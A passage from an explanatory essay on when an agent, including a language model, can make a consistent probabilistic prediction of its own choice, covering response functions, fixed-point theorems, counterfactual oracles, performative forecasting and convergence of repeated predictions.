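# Predicting one's own randomized choice: when a self-prediction can be consistent

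## How a self-prediction changes the choice it predicts

A self-prediction is a forecast that an agent makes of its own future choice. If the agent chooses at random, the forecast is a probability or a list of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of picking option A and a 30% chance of picking option B. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, a self-prediction may change the choice it predicts, because the agent still knows the forecast when it chooses. This change can make the stated probability true or false.

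Economists and sociologists had the same problem with public forecasts long ago. A published price forecast, for instance, can move the market it is about. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate from Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 through Robert Merton, Herbert Simon and Karl Popper to present-day machine learning, where researchers use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In self-prediction, the forecaster is also the reader whose behaviour shifts.

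### Output distributions and contexts

An agent's output distribution is the set of probabilities with which it picks each option in a given context, where the context is everything the agent conditions on when it chooses. Game theorists use a related term, mixed strategy, for a plan to choose among options with set probabilities. The output distribution can differ from the plan. For example, a goalkeeper may plan to dive left 60% of the time but, in front of a crowd, dive left 80% of the time. A self-prediction is about the output distribution, which in this example is the 80% rate.

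A language model's context is all the text before the choice, including text the model wrote. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function. The distribution assigns each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability that depends on the tokens so far. The sampling function uses those probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 from an outside generator to choose a token. If the tokens are laid end to end along a line of length 1, each as long as its probability, the function returns the token at the point given by the random number. For example, if "Heads" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.51 and "Tails" covers the rest, a draw of 0.3 gives heads and a draw of 0.8 gives tails. The new token joins the context, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. A setting called temperature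 sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70/30 split becomes roughly 84/16. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, so a 51/49 split in favor of heads gives heads every time.

### From the question to the choice

Suppose an agent picks A with probability π(A | c) in a context c that contains no question about its probabilities. If someone then asks how likely it is to pick A, the question q becomes part of the context and the probability becomes π(A | c, q), which may differ from π(A | c). The agent's answer, a probability p, also becomes part of the context, so the agent then picks A with probability π(A | c, q, p). An agent that reports π(A | c) therefore leaves out the effects of both the question and its own answer, while one that reports π(A | c, q) accounts for the question but not the answer.

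The argument establishes only that the three numbers can differ. How much they differ depends on the agent, though in chatbots a little earlier text can clearly change a choice a lot. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, asked four chatbots for their favourite animal, ten times each in fresh conversations, and got "octopus" 37 times out of 40. Twelve other conversations began with a request for the second-favourite animal, and the chatbots named the octopus in eleven of them. When then asked for their favourite, they chose crows, ravens or corvids in general eight times and the octopus twice. The trials are few, and they don't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the written answer, since a chatbot that has just ranked the octopus second would contradict itself by ranking it first. A question about probabilities might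 also have a much weaker effect than a question about rankings.

Writing down a prediction can also affect the choice for reasons unrelated to consistency. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a token already in the context becomes more likely to appear again. It extends this to whole sentences, whose gain in log-probability is the sum of their tokens' gains. If the hypothesis holds, a model that writes "A, with probability 0.7" just before choosing between A and B should become more likely to write "A" again. If it lists both options, both names are in the context, and the direction of the effect is harder to predict. The wording of a prediction may therefore affect the choice even when the stated probability is the same.

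The question and the answer affect a self-prediction in different ways. Suppose someone deletes the agent's answer from the context before the agent chooses. The choice then comes from π(A | c, q), a distribution that the question has shifted but the answer cannot affect. Reporting it accurately may be hard, because the agent has to know how being asked affects its choice, but this is the ordinary difficulty of getting a fact right. If the answer stays in the context, each possible answer produces its own distribution, so the number the agent is trying to report depends on the number it gives, which creates a loop.

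Deleting the answer must remove it from everything the agent conditions on. Some language models reason in text before they reply, and a probability in that text affects the choice just as one in the reply does, even if the user never sees the reasoning.

### The response function and its fixed points

An agent's report is the probability it states for its own choice. The response function f gives the agent's output distribution f(p) after it reports p. In the notation above, f(p) = π(A | c, q, p). With two options, a single number is enough, since B gets the remaining probability. With more options, p and f(p) are lists of probabilities. A report comes true exactly when f(p) = p. Such a p is a fixed point of f, which is what "consistent self-prediction" means here.

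An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can lie. An agent picks A 70% of the time when nobody asks about its probabilities. When somebody asks and then removes the answer before the choice, it picks A 50% of the time. When its report p stays in view, it picks A with probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

Suppose that an agent that announces a probability p of picking A then picks A with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. If it knows its ordinary habits well and announces 0.7, it picks A with probability 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55. If it allows for the effect of the question and announces 0.5, it picks A with probability 0.45, so its prediction is closer but still wrong. The prediction is correct only if p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4.

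| Report p | Probability of A afterwards, f(p) | Error of the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 too low |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 too high |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.15 too high |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 too high |

The error is always half the distance between the report and 0.4. The agent returns to its ordinary 70% chance of picking A only if it reports that it is certain to pick A, and that report is then false. Nothing in its earlier behaviour points to 0.4, because it doesn't pick A 40% of the time either when left alone or when asked with the answer removed. Someone who had watched the agent for years without ever asking it anything could not work out the consistent report, because that requires knowing f.

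In this example, each percentage point added to the reported probability of A raises the actual probability by only half a point. A contrary agent might have f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, so that a higher report makes A less likely, and its consistent report is 0.6. Other response functions have several consistent reports or none.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition for an AI system that makes forecasts without pursuing goals of its own. For a prediction q that the system releases about a statement y, given information x, the condition is q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)), where Q is the system's probability estimate. The "do" comes from causal modelling and marks an intervention, which means setting the answer to q and working out what follows, without treating that answer as evidence about what produced it.

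The response function f covers only the effect of the announcement itself, which can differ from the correlation between announcements and choices. If an agent's leanings vary from day to day, it may often both announce high numbers and pick A on the days when it leans towards A. Its announcements and choices would then be strongly correlated even if the announcements had no effect. With a language model, an experimenter can measure f quite directly by writing each possible report into the context and reading off the probabilities of A and B.

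The work of Bengio and colleagues also helps locate the circularity. The fixed-point problem arises only when something has to select the number to announce. The function f itself is not paradoxical, because each announced number has a single answer. In the invented example, if the agent announces 0.7, the probability of A is 0.55. In their design, a separate piece of code selects the number by written rules that people can audit, while the predictor only estimates what each announcement would lead to.

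### Predictions that the agent never writes down

Removing the written answer does not always remove the loop, because an agent may form an unstated expectation about its own choice, and that expectation may influence the choice. For example, someone who privately expects to accept a second drink may resist it less. Like a written report, an unstated expectation is accurate only if holding it leads the agent to make the choice with the expected probability. An outside observer sees neither the expectation nor its influence. In the invented example, the 50% for a deleted answer already includes any effect of the agent's unstated expectation.

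It is unclear whether language models form expectations of this kind, but they do seem to settle some things before they write. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave a model eight open requests, such as naming a food and explaining what makes it interesting, and sampled fifty replies to each. After chat training, the model's replies concentrated on far fewer topics than before. When the experimenters forced a reply to open on a different topic, the model's later word choices became less certain, which is consistent with it having already committed to a topic. Committing to a topic is different from estimating the probability of choosing it, so the finding supports only the weaker claim that something unwritten can influence the choice.

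*A case for LLMs as self predictors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. For example, an agent grabs a glass of water because it believes that it will. On this view, an unwritten prediction is part of how the agent chooses, so the feedback is no longer an outside disturbance. The definition is too broad, as the essay acknowledges, because the belief that one will be hydrated also fits it, even though being hydrated is a result of the actual action, drinking. The essay tries to fix this by picking out a smaller set of such beliefs.

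### When asking makes no difference

This analysis assumes that the report affects the choice, but some ways of choosing make that assumption false. Suppose an agent has a randomizer, an outside source of random numbers, and adopts a rule before anybody asks for a prediction. It will draw a number between 0 and 1, pick A if the number is below 0.7, and otherwise pick B. If the agent keeps to the rule, it picks A with probability 0.7 whether it announces 0.7, announces 0.2, or is never asked. The response function f is therefore constant, and its only fixed point is 0.7. This is also the probability of A when nobody asks, so the problem disappears. Heitzig proves a matching result for a scheme in which a forecaster announces a set of probabilities instead of a single one. When f is constant, the set shrinks to the one ordinary probability.

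A randomizer solves the problem only for an agent that fixes its threshold beforehand and does not revise it after reading its own report. A language model already uses an outside random number for every token, and in Simmons's description that number is independent of the user's text. But the model computes the boundary between A and B from the whole context, including its own report, so in the invented example announcing 0.7 puts the boundary at 0.55.

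An agent that follows the threshold rule most of the time still gets most of the benefit. Suppose it follows the rule nine times in ten and otherwise chooses as in the invented example. Then f(p) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5p) = 0.65 + 0.05p. If the agent announces 0.7, the actual probability is 0.685, and the difference would take thousands of trials to detect. The fixed point is about 0.684. An agent with an overwhelming reason to pick A is in a similar position without any randomizer, because nothing it says about itself will change the choice much.

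### Counterfactual and self-referential questions

"How likely are you to pick A?" can mean how likely the agent would be to pick A if nobody asked (the counterfactual reading) or how likely it is to pick A once it has answered (the self-referential reading). In the invented example, the correct answer is 0.7 on the counterfactual reading and 0.4 on the self-referential one.

A counterfactual answer cannot make itself false, because it describes what the agent does in context c, and nothing the agent says in another context changes that. If an agent would pick A 70% of the time in c, its answer "0.7, had you not asked" is true even if giving that answer leads it to pick A only 55% of the time. Many tests of self-knowledge ask counterfactual questions, which keeps the prediction from affecting the choice it describes. In *Me, Myself, and π*, for example, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026)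 ask a language model which word will come fifth in its reply to a given prompt, and compare the answer with what the model writes when it gets the prompt by itself.

A question about how often a chatbot would make a choice can refer to fresh conversations or to the current one, and the two readings are easy to confuse. At the end of the conversations about animals, Schwitzgebel asked the chatbots what percentage of the time they would name the octopus as their favourite. ChatGPT and Grok said zero or close to it. That is badly wrong as a description of fresh conversations, but it may well have been right as a forecast for the conversation they were in, where most had just named a corvid. The ambiguity doesn't fully explain the chatbots' errors, because they also got a plainly counterfactual question wrong. When asked whether they would have chosen the octopus if the favourite had come up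 first, they said no or probably not in all ten conversations where the question applied.

Some designers of AI oracles, systems that only answer questions, deliberately prefer the counterfactual question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests preventing self-fulfilling prophecies by asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's output has no influence on the world, for instance because somebody deletes it at once. The paper also warns that if this assumption flatly contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer can look valid. An agent that has never acted without first stating its odds might face this problem when somebody asks how it would act if nobody had requested them.

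Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out how to train an oracle to give the counterfactual answer. On rare occasions, which they call erasures, nobody reads the oracle's answer, and an automatic process compares it with what happens. The oracle earns a reward for accuracy only on those occasions, so its best policy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

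In one experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company whose forecast became public made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would make 6 when nobody reads its forecast, the counterfactual forecast is 6. Publishing that forecast changes the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, which makes the forecast wrong. A public forecast p is correct only if p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. During training, the network's error on unread forecasts went to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not.

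Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question because someone who has asked it and read the answer is not in a world where nobody learns the answer. They never were, since they knew when they asked that they would read it. If the outcome depends on what the asker comes to believe, the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. A reader of the public forecast of 6 faces a company that makes 7.8. Similarly, 0.7 doesn't help someone about to bet on the agent in the invented example, because the agent makes its choice after its announcement. So Heitzig keeps to the self-referential question, even though it may have more than one consistent answer.

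The objection is sound for an asker who wants to know what will happen next, but people ask for other reasons too. An engineer may question an agent once to learn how it behaves in thousands of ordinary runs in which nobody asks. The engineer needs the 0.7 figure, and 0.4 would be seriously misleading. Other people ask because they want warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A forecast that a dam will fail serves its purpose if it leads someone to repair the dam. A self-consistent forecast would instead give the chance of failure that remains after everyone has reacted to the forecast, which is of little use to somebody deciding whether to send a repair crew.

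Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. With such a question, the gap between the two readings doesn't matter to an asker who only needs to know which option is likelier. It does matter in the invented example, where the agent favours A by 70 to 30 when nobody asks, but favours B by 60 to 40 after the only report that comes true.

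## When a consistent self-prediction exists

The response functions so far have been straight lines, so simple algebra was enough to find the consistent report. A real agent's response function is harder to write down. But if f has a few general properties, we can still prove that a consistent report exists, even if we can't tell where it lies.

### The proof for two options

Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, and suppose f is continuous, so a small enough change in the report p makes only a tiny change in the actual probability f(p). The gap f(p) − p is the actual probability of A minus the reported one. At p = 0 the gap is f(0), which is at least 0 because it is a probability. At p = 1 the gap is f(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because f(1) is at most 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and at that p, f(p) = p.

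The agent can be contrary, suggestible or erratic, and the proof still works as long as f doesn't jump. The proof doesn't show where the fixed point is or how many there are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see the forecast decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

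f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. A forecast of 50% makes the probability of a run 47.6%, so it is inaccurate.

### Definite predictions and Brouwer's theorem

The proof works for probabilities, but it can fail for definite predictions such as "you will pick A". *Fixed points and free will*, an online essay, starts from a challenge by the economist Bryan Caplan. He argued that if physics settles everything, somebody should be able to tell him whether he will raise his arm in five seconds, with his reaction to the prediction already taken into account. He would then do the opposite. The essay points out that even a very simple, completely deterministic program can do this. If it reads a bit and prints the opposite one, nobody can truthfully tell it what it will print.

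The same thing happens with more options. Suppose an agent plays paper when told it will play rock, scissors when told paper, and rock when told scissors. No definite prediction comes true. If the agent is instead told probabilities, it plays paper with the probability predicted for rock, scissors with the probability predicted for paper, and rock with the probability predicted for scissors. A prediction of one third for each then comes true.

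Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers any finite number of options. With n options, a report is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. For three options these lists form a triangle, and for four a tetrahedron, with each corner giving one option probability 1. By the theorem, every continuous function from such a set into itself has at least one fixed point. The set must be closed, bounded and convex (containing every mixture of its points). A ring is not convex, and rotating it moves every point. The rock-paper-scissors agent rotates a triangle, which leaves its centre fixed.

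### When there is exactly one

Continuity allows several consistent reports, as the bank run shows. A limit on how strongly the report affects the choice leaves only one. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if changing the report by some amount never changes the actual probability by more than L times that amount:

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q|.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a response function with L below 1 has exactly one fixed point. There can't be two, because if p and q were different fixed points, the distance between f(p) and f(q) would equal the distance between p and q, but L below 1 requires it to be smaller. With more than two options, the same argument applies to distances between lists of probabilities.

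The condition also limits how far a wrong report can be from the fixed point. If a report p differs from the resulting probability f(p) by some error, its distance from the fixed point is at most that error divided by 1 − L. In the invented example from the previous section, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so L is 0.5 and the fixed point is 0.4. A report of 0.7 results in a probability of 0.55, so the error is 0.15 and the limit is 0.3, which is also the report's actual distance from the fixed point.

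Banach's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a unique consistent report. In the bank run, the slope of f at 0.6 is about 1.2, so the condition fails, and there are three fixed points. But a contrary agent with two options, whose f falls as p rises, has exactly one consistent report if f is continuous, however steep f is. The gap f(p) − p also falls as p rises, so it can cross zero only once.

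### An agent with no consistent report

A threshold agent picks A if told that its probability p of picking A is below 1/2, and otherwise it picks B. Its response function is f(p) = 1 for p below 1/2 and f(p) = 0 from 1/2 upwards. If told 0.3, it is certain to pick A, and if told 0.8, it is certain to pick B. Every report is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and only a report of exactly 1/2 reaches that minimum.

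Most of the proof for two options still applies to this agent. Its response is always a probability, and the gap is 1 at p = 0 and −1 at p = 1. The proof fails only because the response is discontinuous at p = 1/2, where the gap drops from slightly more than +1/2 to −1/2 without being zero in between.

A consistent report exists again if the jump is smoothed. Suppose the probability of A stays at 1 for reports up to 0.495, then falls steadily to 0 at 0.515. This agent is nearly as contrary as the threshold agent, but f is now continuous and has a fixed point at about 0.505. *Fixed points and free will* describes another contrarian, who picks one action for certain if the announced probabilities are roughly equal and chooses uniformly at random if they are far from equal. This contrarian has no consistent report either, and the essay concludes that anyone who can always defy a prediction must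 respond discontinuously. The author thinks this is testable in principle, since known physics seems to exclude true discontinuities.

A consistent report can exist even when f is discontinuous. If the threshold agent tossed a fair coin when told exactly 1/2, a report of 1/2 would be correct, although f would still jump at that point.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalizes this repair to agents that have a set of acceptable responses instead of a single one. Suppose a goalkeeper has to announce the probability of diving left before a penalty, and the striker then shoots at the side the goalkeeper is less likely to cover. The goalkeeper does best to dive left after announcing less than 1/2 and right after announcing more, which makes the goalkeeper a threshold agent even without any wish to be contrary. At exactly 1/2, neither player has a reason to prefer either side, so any probability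 of diving left is acceptable, including 1/2 itself.

Let F(p) denote the set of acceptable responses to the report p. Kakutani's theorem requires that F(p) is never empty and always convex, and that F has a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of reports approaches p, and acceptable responses to those reports approach some q, then q is an acceptable response to p. If these conditions hold, some report p belongs to its own set F(p). For the goalkeeper, that report is 1/2. If an undecided goalkeeper would accept only the two certainties, F(1/2) would contain only 0 and 1. It would not be convex, and there would be no consistent report.

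Kakutani's theorem shows only that the agent could make the report true without acting against its own preferences. A goalkeeper who announces a 1/2 chance of diving right and then always dives right hasn't acted against their preferences either, even though the announcement is false.

### Reports in whole percentages

People and language models rarely report a probability to many decimal places. Suppose the agent can report only multiples of 1/N, so that N = 100 gives whole percentages. The fixed point may fall between two of these multiples, and then no permitted report is exactly right.

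The error is small if f isn't too steep. Let f have Lipschitz constant L. Then f is continuous and has a fixed point p\*, and the nearest permitted report r is at most 1/(2N) away from it. The error of r is

|f(r) − r| ≤ |f(r) − f(p\*)| + |p\* − r| ≤ L/(2N) + 1/(2N) = (L + 1)/(2N).

The middle step uses f(p\*) = p\*. With N = 100 and L = 1, the bound is 2/200, so at least one whole-percentage prediction is off by at most one percentage point.

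Some agents reach the bound. For example, an agent that reports p and then picks A with probability 1.01 − p, capped at 1, has its fixed point at 0.505. If it reports 50%, it picks A with probability 51%, and if it reports 51%, it picks A with probability 50%. Both reports are off by one percentage point, and every other whole percentage is off by more.

Steep responses allow larger errors. The smoothed threshold agent has L = 50, so the bound is 51/200, or 25.5 percentage points. If it reports 50%, it picks A 75% of the time, and if it reports 51%, it picks A 25% of the time. A consistent report exists near 50.5%, but the existence proof has little practical value for an agent limited to whole percentages, because its best report is still off by 25 points.

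With more than two options, rounding is less accurate because the rounded numbers must still add up to 1. You can always round each entry up or down to keep that total, which moves every entry by less than 1/N. If L limits the largest change in any entry, the error in each entry is below (L + 1)/N, twice the bound for two options.

### Numbers that arrive as text

Continuity is a reasonable physical assumption for some systems. *Fixed points and free will* gives the example of a transistor, whose resistance changes continuously with the voltage on its gate. But a language model receives "49%" and "50%" as different strings of tokens, and nothing in its design forces it to treat them almost alike. In its training data, "50%" may have appeared mostly near coin tosses and "100%" mostly near promises. The model may also respond differently to "0.7", "70%" and "seven in ten", in which case f isn't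 a function of the probability unless the format is fixed. A user can also build the threshold agent deliberately, by telling an instruction-following model to pick A if the stated number is below 50 and B otherwise.

Continuity does not restrict f when the list of permitted reports is finite, because there are no reports between neighbours for f to jump over. A version of the two-option proof still works if we limit how much the actual probability changes from each report to the next. Suppose the reports run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N, and let r be the last report for which the actual probability is at least r. If r is 1, the report is exactly true. Otherwise r is too low or exactly right, and the next report, r + 1/N, is too high. Their two errors add up to 1/N plus the drop in the actual probability between them. If neighbouring reports never change the actual probability by more than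 d, the smaller error is at most (1/N + d)/2. For whole percentages (N = 100) and d = 0.03, some report is within two percentage points of the truth.

A language model with a finite list of possible reports has a nearly consistent report if its response changes gradually from one report to the next. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Sampling temperature also affects whether a consistent report exists. At temperature zero, a language model always chooses the most likely token, so if each option is a single token, one option has probability 1. The contrary agent from the previous section, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, has a consistent report of 0.6. Its probability of A exceeds 1/2 for reports below 0.8, so at temperature zero it always picks A after a report below 0.8 and B after one above 0.8. It is then a threshold agent and no longer has a consistent report.

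### The dispute over public forecasts

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, takes up the argument in Morgenstern's 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In one of Morgenstern's examples, Sherlock Holmes flees from Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to travel to Dover, Moriarty will go there to catch him, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee this too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends.

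Two publications answered Morgenstern's doubt in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, treated a market price, and Herbert Simon treated election polls, which can move voters towards the leading candidate or the trailing one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the shared argument. Let P be the published forecast and p = R(P) the value that follows, where the function R includes people's responses to the forecast. If R is continuous and bounded, Brouwer's theorem gives a forecast P\* with R(P\*) = P\*. Probabilities are always bounded, but prices have no natural ceiling, so boundedness has to be assumed for them. If every published price made the actual price one unit higher than announced, R would be continuous but unbounded, and no forecast would be correct.

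A consistent prediction can exist even if correcting the forecast step by step never reaches it. If f(p) = 1 − p, the report 0.5 is consistent, but a report of 0.7 leads to a probability of 0.3, a corrected report of 0.3 leads to 0.7, and the corrections alternate forever. The theorem is commonly misread as a claim about such corrections. The philosopher Roger Buck argued in 1963 that a correct public forecast is possible provided that successive corrections, each allowing for the public's reaction to the last, converge. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood their theorem.

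Palacio-Vera's main objection is that the forecaster has to know R to find P\*, and R depends on how far people believe the forecast. So a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster can identify. An agent predicting itself has the same problem with f.

Other critics disputed the mathematics. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon should not have used continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same objection in a letter to a newspaper. Barrow (1998), in *In short*, wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He wanted to reconcile Simon's result with arguments by Karl Popper and Donald MacKay that rule out predictions of this kind.

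The objection is correct for definite predictions of definite choices, as Caplan's example of the raised arm shows. It is much weaker against forecasts of vote shares. In an election with a million voters, forecasts to the nearest vote form a grid with N equal to a million, and the error bound is tiny unless voters react very sharply to small changes in the forecast. The objection also doesn't apply to agents that choose at random, because the report is about their probabilities, which can vary continuously even though their choices are discrete.

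*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes a different objection, that Simon's proof depends mainly on assumptions about society and that the mathematics adds little. I find this harder to answer in general.

 The objection has force, because continuity is a claim about how people react to what they read, and no theorem can establish it.

Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later stated the result more cautiously, saying that a correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had already found exceptions in a model of general exchange under uncertainty. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

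A hypothetical market shows one way this can happen. Suppose a crop's price is 60 in wet years and 40 in dry years when traders don't know which kind of year it is. When they do know, their trading evens out the difference and the price is 50 in both. The forecaster knows the kind of year, but the traders have only the forecast. If the forecaster publishes different prices for wet and dry years, the traders can infer the year, the price is 50 either way, and at least one forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes the same price for both, the traders learn nothing, the price is 60 or 40, and the forecast is wrong in at least one kind of year. No trader is trying to make the forecast wrong. The price jumps because even a tiny difference between the two forecasts reveals the year. A forecaster who announced "60 or 40, depending on the year" regardless of the weather would be right.

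Perdomo avoids the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomize and requiring accuracy only on average. With the threshold agent, a forecaster could announce 0.49 in about half of all cases and 0.50 in the rest. The agent picks A after every 0.49 and B after every 0.50, so the average forecast and the frequency of A can both be about 49.5%. Perdomo proves that such forecasts exist for any response, even a discontinuous one, and that they can pass a list of statistical tests fixed beforehand. But each announcement to the threshold agent is still wrong by about 50 points, and testing the 0.49 and 0.50 cases separately would reveal the error. Randomized forecasts are useful over a long series of predictions, but much less useful to someone who has to act on a single one.

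### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Another way to get a correct forecast is to change what it is about. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials respond to an epidemic forecast. They order social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2. A forecast above 1/2 therefore leads to distancing and few infections, while any other forecast leads to no distancing and many infections, so no forecast is correct. This case works the same way as the threshold agent, except at exactly 1/2.

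Suppose the forecaster instead gives one probability for each policy, saying that many infections are certain without distancing and few are certain with it. Officials read this forecast and choose distancing. The forecast is correct, and would have been correct under either policy, because the announcement affects infections only through the policy.

Boeken and colleagues generalize this to a theorem about causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A conditioning variable, such as the policy, separates the forecast from the outcome if the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once that variable's value is given. This holds, for instance, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the variable and no hidden cause affects both the variable and the outcome. They prove that a graph has this separation exactly when every model compatible with the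 graph has a correct conditional forecast.

For one direction of the proof, separation means that the distribution of the outcome for each policy is the same whatever the forecaster announces, so announcing that distribution is correct. For the other direction, suppose the graph contains a route from forecast to outcome that bypasses the conditioning variable. Boeken and colleagues construct a model in which the forecast affects the outcome through that route. The outcome follows one distribution unless the forecaster announces that distribution, in which case it follows another. No forecast is correct in this model, and the model is consistent with the graph, so the graph alone can't guarantee a correct forecast.

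The theorem covers every model that fits a graph, including those with jumps, but a particular model may have a correct forecast without any separation. For example, if f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a report of 0.4 is correct even though the agent reacts directly to its own report. Brouwer's theorem needs an assumption about how smoothly the agent responds, and the theorem of Boeken and colleagues needs one about the routes by which the report can have an effect. Whether a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would give the correct conditional forecast is a separate problem.

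When the outcome is the agent's own choice, another person's reaction to the prediction can sometimes serve as the policy. Suppose an employer asks an employee how likely she is to resign, and may raise her pay after hearing the answer. Her answer, "80% at my present pay, 10% with a raise", can stay true whatever the employer does, provided that it affects her only through her pay. That condition fails if saying "80%" out loud also strengthens her resolve to leave.

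Inside an agent, the obvious candidate is a plan. Suppose the agent from the previous section, which picks A if its random draw is below a threshold t, makes a report that can affect its choice only by changing t. Then "if I settle on the threshold t, I will pick A with probability t" is true whatever the agent reports. Although the draw also comes just before the choice, conditioning on it instead doesn't work, because a report that moves the threshold can still change the choice. For example, given a draw of 0.6, the agent picks A if its threshold is 0.7 and B if its threshold is 0.55.

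A language model doesn't normally have such a bottleneck, because its report stays in the context and can affect the choice directly, even if the model writes out a plan in between. An engineer could create a bottleneck by copying only the plan into a fresh conversation and having the model choose there. The conditional forecast would then be a table of the probability of A given each possible plan.

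The table wouldn't give the probability that the agent picks A, which was the original question. Calculating that would also require the probability that the agent adopts each plan, and the report can change those probabilities. If most of the uncertainty is about which plan the agent will adopt, the table removes very little of it. Predicting the plan also raises the same fixed-point problem as predicting the choice.

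## How repeated prediction and learning find a consistent report

An agent that knows a consistent report exists can look for one by trial and error. The agent reports p, someone measures how often it then picks each option, and the agent reports those frequencies, f(p), the next time. If f is continuous and the reports converge, their limit is a fixed point of f, which is a consistent report.

Repeated prediction works very well for the agent with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Starting from 0.7, its reports are 0.7, 0.55, 0.475, 0.4375 and so on, each half as far from the consistent report of 0.4 as the one before. After ten rounds the error is about 0.0003.

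### The slope at the fixed point

Whether the method works near a fixed point p\* depends on the slope s of the response function there. If a report misses p\* by a small amount e, then

f(p\* + e) ≈ p\* + s·e,

so each round multiplies the error by about s. When s lies between −1 and 1, the errors shrink and the fixed point is attracting. When s is above 1 or below −1, they grow and the fixed point is repelling. If s is negative, the reports land alternately above and below p\*.

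With more than two options, the slope becomes a matrix. Oesterheld and colleagues give the corresponding condition: every eigenvalue of the matrix at the fixed point has absolute value below 1. The reports then converge from any start close enough to the fixed point.

Their bank-run example contains both kinds of fixed point. The slopes of f at the three accurate forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. So 0.1 and 0.9 attract and 0.6 repels. Suppose the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the last forecast produced:

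| Round | Starting from 55% | Starting from 65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |

Forecasts that start below 60% lead to 10%, and those that start above 60% lead to 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% is accurate, but a newspaper that started at 59.9% would drift away from it, slowly at first, because the gap grows by only about a fifth each round.

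In other cases the reports don't converge. One example is a strongly contrary agent with f(p) = 0.5 − 1.5(p − 0.5), where results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. Its only fixed point is 0.5, where the slope is −1.5. Starting from 0.6, the reports are 0.6, 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625 and 1, then alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The agent is then reporting certainty every time, and each report differs from the actual probability by 1, the largest possible error.

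These reports overshoot, and smaller steps cure that. Instead of jumping to f(p), the agent can move a fraction a of the way there:

next report = p + a(f(p) − p).

With a = 1/2, the same agent reports 0.6, 0.475, 0.506, 0.498 and quickly approaches 0.5. Each round now multiplies the error by 1 + a(s − 1), which is −0.25 here. For any slope s below 1, a small enough a puts this factor between −1 and 1, so the error shrinks. For a slope above 1, the factor stays above 1 whatever a is, so reducing a never makes nearby reports move toward the 60% forecast of a bank run.

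### Performative prediction

Machine-learning engineers routinely run this kind of iteration, often without intending to. When a model's predictions change the outcomes it is meant to predict and its accuracy drops, they retrain it on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when such retraining settles on a stable model, and their paper started the field of that name. One of their examples is a bank that charges high interest to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

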